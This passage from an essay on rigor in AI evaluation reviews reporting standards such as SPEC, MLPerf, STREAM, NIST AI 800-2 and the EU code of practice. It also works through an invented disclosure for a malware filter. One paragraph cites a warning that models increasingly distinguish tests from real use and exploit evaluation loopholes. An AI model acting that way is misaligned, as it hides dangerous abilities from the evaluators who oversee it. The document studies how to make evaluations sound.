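where *θᵢ* is the model's ability on the question, *s*(*xᵢ*) is the effect of the wording and *εᵢ* is random error. Most benchmarks use only one wording per question. Asking the same question many times averages out *εᵢ* but leaves *s*(*xᵢ*) in the score. To average out the effect of wording, evaluators have to vary the wording and assume that its effects cancel out over natural variations. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which researchers document and justify such assumptions. It comes from a conference position paper, so using it is voluntary.

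The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is mainly for people who build benchmarks. They can use it to check whether only a model with the ability in question can solve a task, whether the grader identifies success correctly, and whether the documentation discloses known weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, counted some empty answers as successes, so an agent that did nothing could score 38% on its airline tasks. Running a do-nothing agent revealed this error, which could not have been found from a disclosed token budget or model version.

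STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, is for developers who publish reports on new models. It draws on consultation with 23 experts and includes a three-page template. NIST's AI 800-2, also voluntary, covers automated benchmark evaluations from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. NIST released it as a draft in January 2026.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further on elicitation. Developers who sign it commit to using elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, reducing the risk of underestimating the model, and matching the effort that people who misuse it could realistically make. Signing is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, signatories send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the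 office can check them even if the details are never published. The code doesn't specify how many tokens or hours of work to spend on elicitation, so the office will have to judge what counts as state of the art.

### From errors to rules

The table pairs each of the main errors in AI evaluation and systems research with a rule that would help expose it. Some of the rules would need adapting because they were written for computers or for a different kind of test.

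| Error | Rule that would help to expose it | What disclosure alone cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baseline | Hoefler and Belli: identify the baseline and give its absolute performance | Someone still has to tune the baseline or find its bugs |
| Part of a benchmark presented as the whole | SPEC: run the whole suite or mark the score as an estimate | The missing results remain unknown |
| Too few runs | Hoefler and Belli: give confidence intervals | A bias that is the same in every run |
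| Undocumented memory limits or hardware | SPEC: disclose every setting that differs from the default | Nobody may know yet that a detail matters |
| Tuning to the benchmark | SPEC: no "benchmark specials" | Someone has to test the method on other programs |
| Faulty grader | Agentic Benchmark Checklist: check that the grader recognizes success | Someone has to read the attempts and repair the grader |
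| Solutions in the training data or online | Agentic Benchmark Checklist: check that the task requires the ability | The developer may not know everything the model was trained on |
| Token budget too small | EU code: state-of-the-art elicitation | Only a larger test shows what the model could do |
| Outdated model or missing settings | VERSIO-AI: name the exact model and settings | The result for a newer model |
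| Unsuitable human baseline | STREAM: describe the people and their resources | How better-suited people would have done |
| Harm from a mitigation left out | Van der Kouwe and colleagues: test whatever the defense may slow down | Harm that nobody thought to test |
| Score doesn't match the ability claimed | Evaluation Card: state and justify the assumptions | Experts may disagree about what the ability is |

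SPEC's rule on tuning shows how much judgment such items can require. A compiler method is acceptable if it speeds up an independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the medians of 10 runs with and without it. It is forbidden if it recognizes a SPEC program by name or depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark. If a method meets both tests or neither, SPEC's committee has to decide using less precise indicators.

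The table omits one problem because no reporting rule would expose it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A developer could complete every item truthfully and still report only how the model behaves when it recognizes a test.

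### An example disclosure

Suppose a company adds a filter to its coding assistant to block requests for malware and wants to announce that the filter "leaves coding ability intact". The details and numbers below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed claim | The filter leaves coding ability intact |
| System | Model C-4, version of March 3, with filter version 2 |
| Baseline | The same model and version without the filter; nothing else differs |
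| Date and tester | March 10–14; the company's own evaluation team |
| Tasks | All 500 tasks in a private set of software repairs, 40 of them security-related |
| Separation of data | Nobody used these tasks to train the model or adjust the filter |
| Scaffold and access | The company's standard coding agent; no internet; project histories removed |
| Token budget | 10 million per attempt; 1% of attempts reached it, with and without the filter |
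| Computer | 4 processor cores; 8 GB of memory guaranteed, hard limit of 24 GB |
| Attempts | 5 per task with the filter and 5 without, 5,000 in total |
| Scoring | Automatic tests; an attempt that the filter blocks counts as a failure |
| Exclusions | None; the team repeated 11 attempts after server failures, 6 with the filter and 5 without |
| Limit set in advance | A loss of 2 percentage points, for all tasks and for each type |
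| Overall result | 70.0% without the filter, 69.2% with it; change −0.8 points, 95% interval −2.6 to +1.0 |
| Ordinary tasks (460) | 70.4% with and without; 95% interval for the change −1.9 to +1.9 |
| Security tasks (40) | 65.0% without, 55.0% with; change −10.0 points, 95% interval −16.5 to −3.5 |
| Other overhead | Answers take 0.3 seconds longer; computing cost rises by 2% |
| Protection at this setting | Refuses 91 of 100 malware requests; without the filter, the model refuses 62 |
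| Withheld | The malware requests and the filter's threshold, to avoid helping attackers |
| Raw records | Available to outside evaluators who agree to keep the tasks private |

The company can't make its claim because the overall interval extends to a loss of 2.6 points, beyond the limit of 2. The interval is calculated from the difference between the two success rates on each task. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.21, so the standard error is 0.21/√500, or about 0.94 percentage points.

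If the measured loss stayed at 0.8 points and the scatter came only from variation between attempts, about 12 attempts per task would make the overall interval narrow enough. But the claim would still mislead, because the whole loss comes from the security tasks, where a 10-point drop on 40 of the 500 tasks lowers the average by 0.8 points. Programmers who work on security would notice the filter, though probably no one else would.

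The evidence supports the narrower claim that, for one agent repairing software, the filter changes success on ordinary repairs by less than 2 points and lowers it on security-related repairs by about 10. The company didn't test the writing of new programs, which is also coding.

### Whether rules reduce errors

The best-known evidence is discouraging, since the error rate in van der Kouwe and colleagues' survey was no lower in 2015 than in 2010, the year Heiser published his list of benchmarking errors.

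This is weaker evidence against rules than it seems. Even if every judgment were independent, the 95% interval for the change between the two years would extend almost 7 points in each direction, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. More importantly, Heiser's list was a web page that no conference required anyone to follow. The result suggests that publishing good advice isn't enough, but it doesn't show what would happen if reviewers rejected papers that ignored it.

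Van der Kouwe and colleagues estimate how many errors authors could avoid by following a short set of recommendations. These cover eight errors, including the four easiest to correct: not indicating variation, averaging incorrectly, not specifying hardware, and not specifying software versions. The eight account for 145 of the 231 clear errors in the survey, so avoiding them would reduce the average from 4.6 errors per paper to 1.7. The number of papers with no high-impact errors would rise from 8 to 22. These are the largest improvements the rules could achieve, because the estimate assumes that every author follows every recommendation.

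There is some evidence that checks help. Artifact evaluation may explain the improvement that Fayolle and colleagues noticed at security conferences, but so could other changes during those years. Disclosure helped SPEC deal with Intel's compiler. Each result listed the compiler used, so SPEC could work out which results needed a warning, although companies had published many such results by then.

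Voluntary disclosure by AI companies has declined. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which the average score fell from 58 to 40. The companies' safety frameworks are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 criteria from risk management, and the results ranged from 8% to 34%. Seven scored zero on internal audits. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap with methods already in use.

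California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less or to use phrases such as "as appropriate". A law that set minimum contents for evaluation reports would be harder to avoid in this way.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Checklists are easiest to justify when a missing fact takes almost no effort to supply. Naming the model version takes a few words, but nobody can repeat the experiment without it. A checklist also gives reviewers a standard request to make, so they don't have to notice each omission themselves. Van der Kouwe and colleagues hope that software can eventually set up and run benchmarks in ways that automatically avoid the errors.

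Long checklists are a burden, especially for small research groups, and an item that calls for a new experiment can be expensive. In the invented example, filling in the page might take an hour, but 5,000 attempts at $2 each would cost $10,000. Demanding this for every claim would be unreasonable. A group that can afford only 500 attempts should still be able to publish, with a wider interval and a more cautious claim.

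Companies may also object that disclosure reveals trade secrets. MLPerf partly allows for this by letting an entry for a product that isn't yet on sale depend on a private program, which the company identifies by a checksum, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who later gets the program can use the checksum to check that it is the same one. An AI developer could do the same with a secret prompt or scaffold. But MLPerf doesn't allow private programs in entries for available products, and customers deciding what to buy have good reason to expect more openness.

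Some secrecy about tests of dangerous abilities benefits the public. Publishing the questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge, or the prompts that got past a filter, could help an attacker. It could also put the answers into the training data of future models and ruin the test. Most items in a disclosure don't carry these risks. A developer can report the number of questions, the qualifications of the people who wrote them, the token budget and the share of refusals without revealing any question. A government institute can inspect the rest in private and publish its judgment.

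The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer, because authors can complete a checklist accurately and still make a poor comparison. A paper may state that its baseline used a tenth of the usual learning rate, but a reader who doesn't know the usual rate won't see a problem. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that VERSIO-AI can assess only what authors report. MLPerf addresses this by letting two thirds of the participants exclude an entry that they consider deceptive or that conflicts with the aim of fair and useful results. Few AI leaderboards have people with the knowledge and authority to apply such a rule.

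### Disclosure and independent re-running

Rerunning an experiment can reveal errors that its authors don't know about. Naming the software version would not have revealed the DeepSpeed bug, but training the baseline with other software showed that the baseline's score was too low. The gains of Open-RS also proved doubtful only when Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the models.

But re-running a test depends on disclosure. Chandak and colleagues couldn't settle the dispute over random rewards without the trained models. Companies may also withdraw or change old models later. SPEC requires every component of a tested computer to be on sale within three months of the first publication. If the tester learns that the finished product's overall performance is more than 1.75% below the tested version's, the original result becomes invalid and the tester has to publish a new one. AI developers often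 announce a model's scores before its release. A similar rule would require them to repeat the tests on the version that customers get, including any filters added in the meantime.

Repeating a test exactly shows that the original numbers were genuine but keeps any bias in the setup, so whoever re-runs a test should also try a different scaffold, grader or set of tasks. It helps to do the exact repetition first, because otherwise it may be hard to tell which change caused a different result.

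Re-running everything would be too expensive, but an evaluator can check a sample. If 10 of 100 published scores are seriously wrong, re-running 20 at random has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Developers who don't know which scores will be checked have a reason to take care with all of them. A random sample isn't enough for a claim that a dangerous model is safe to release, so an outside evaluator should repeat the test behind that claim before the release.
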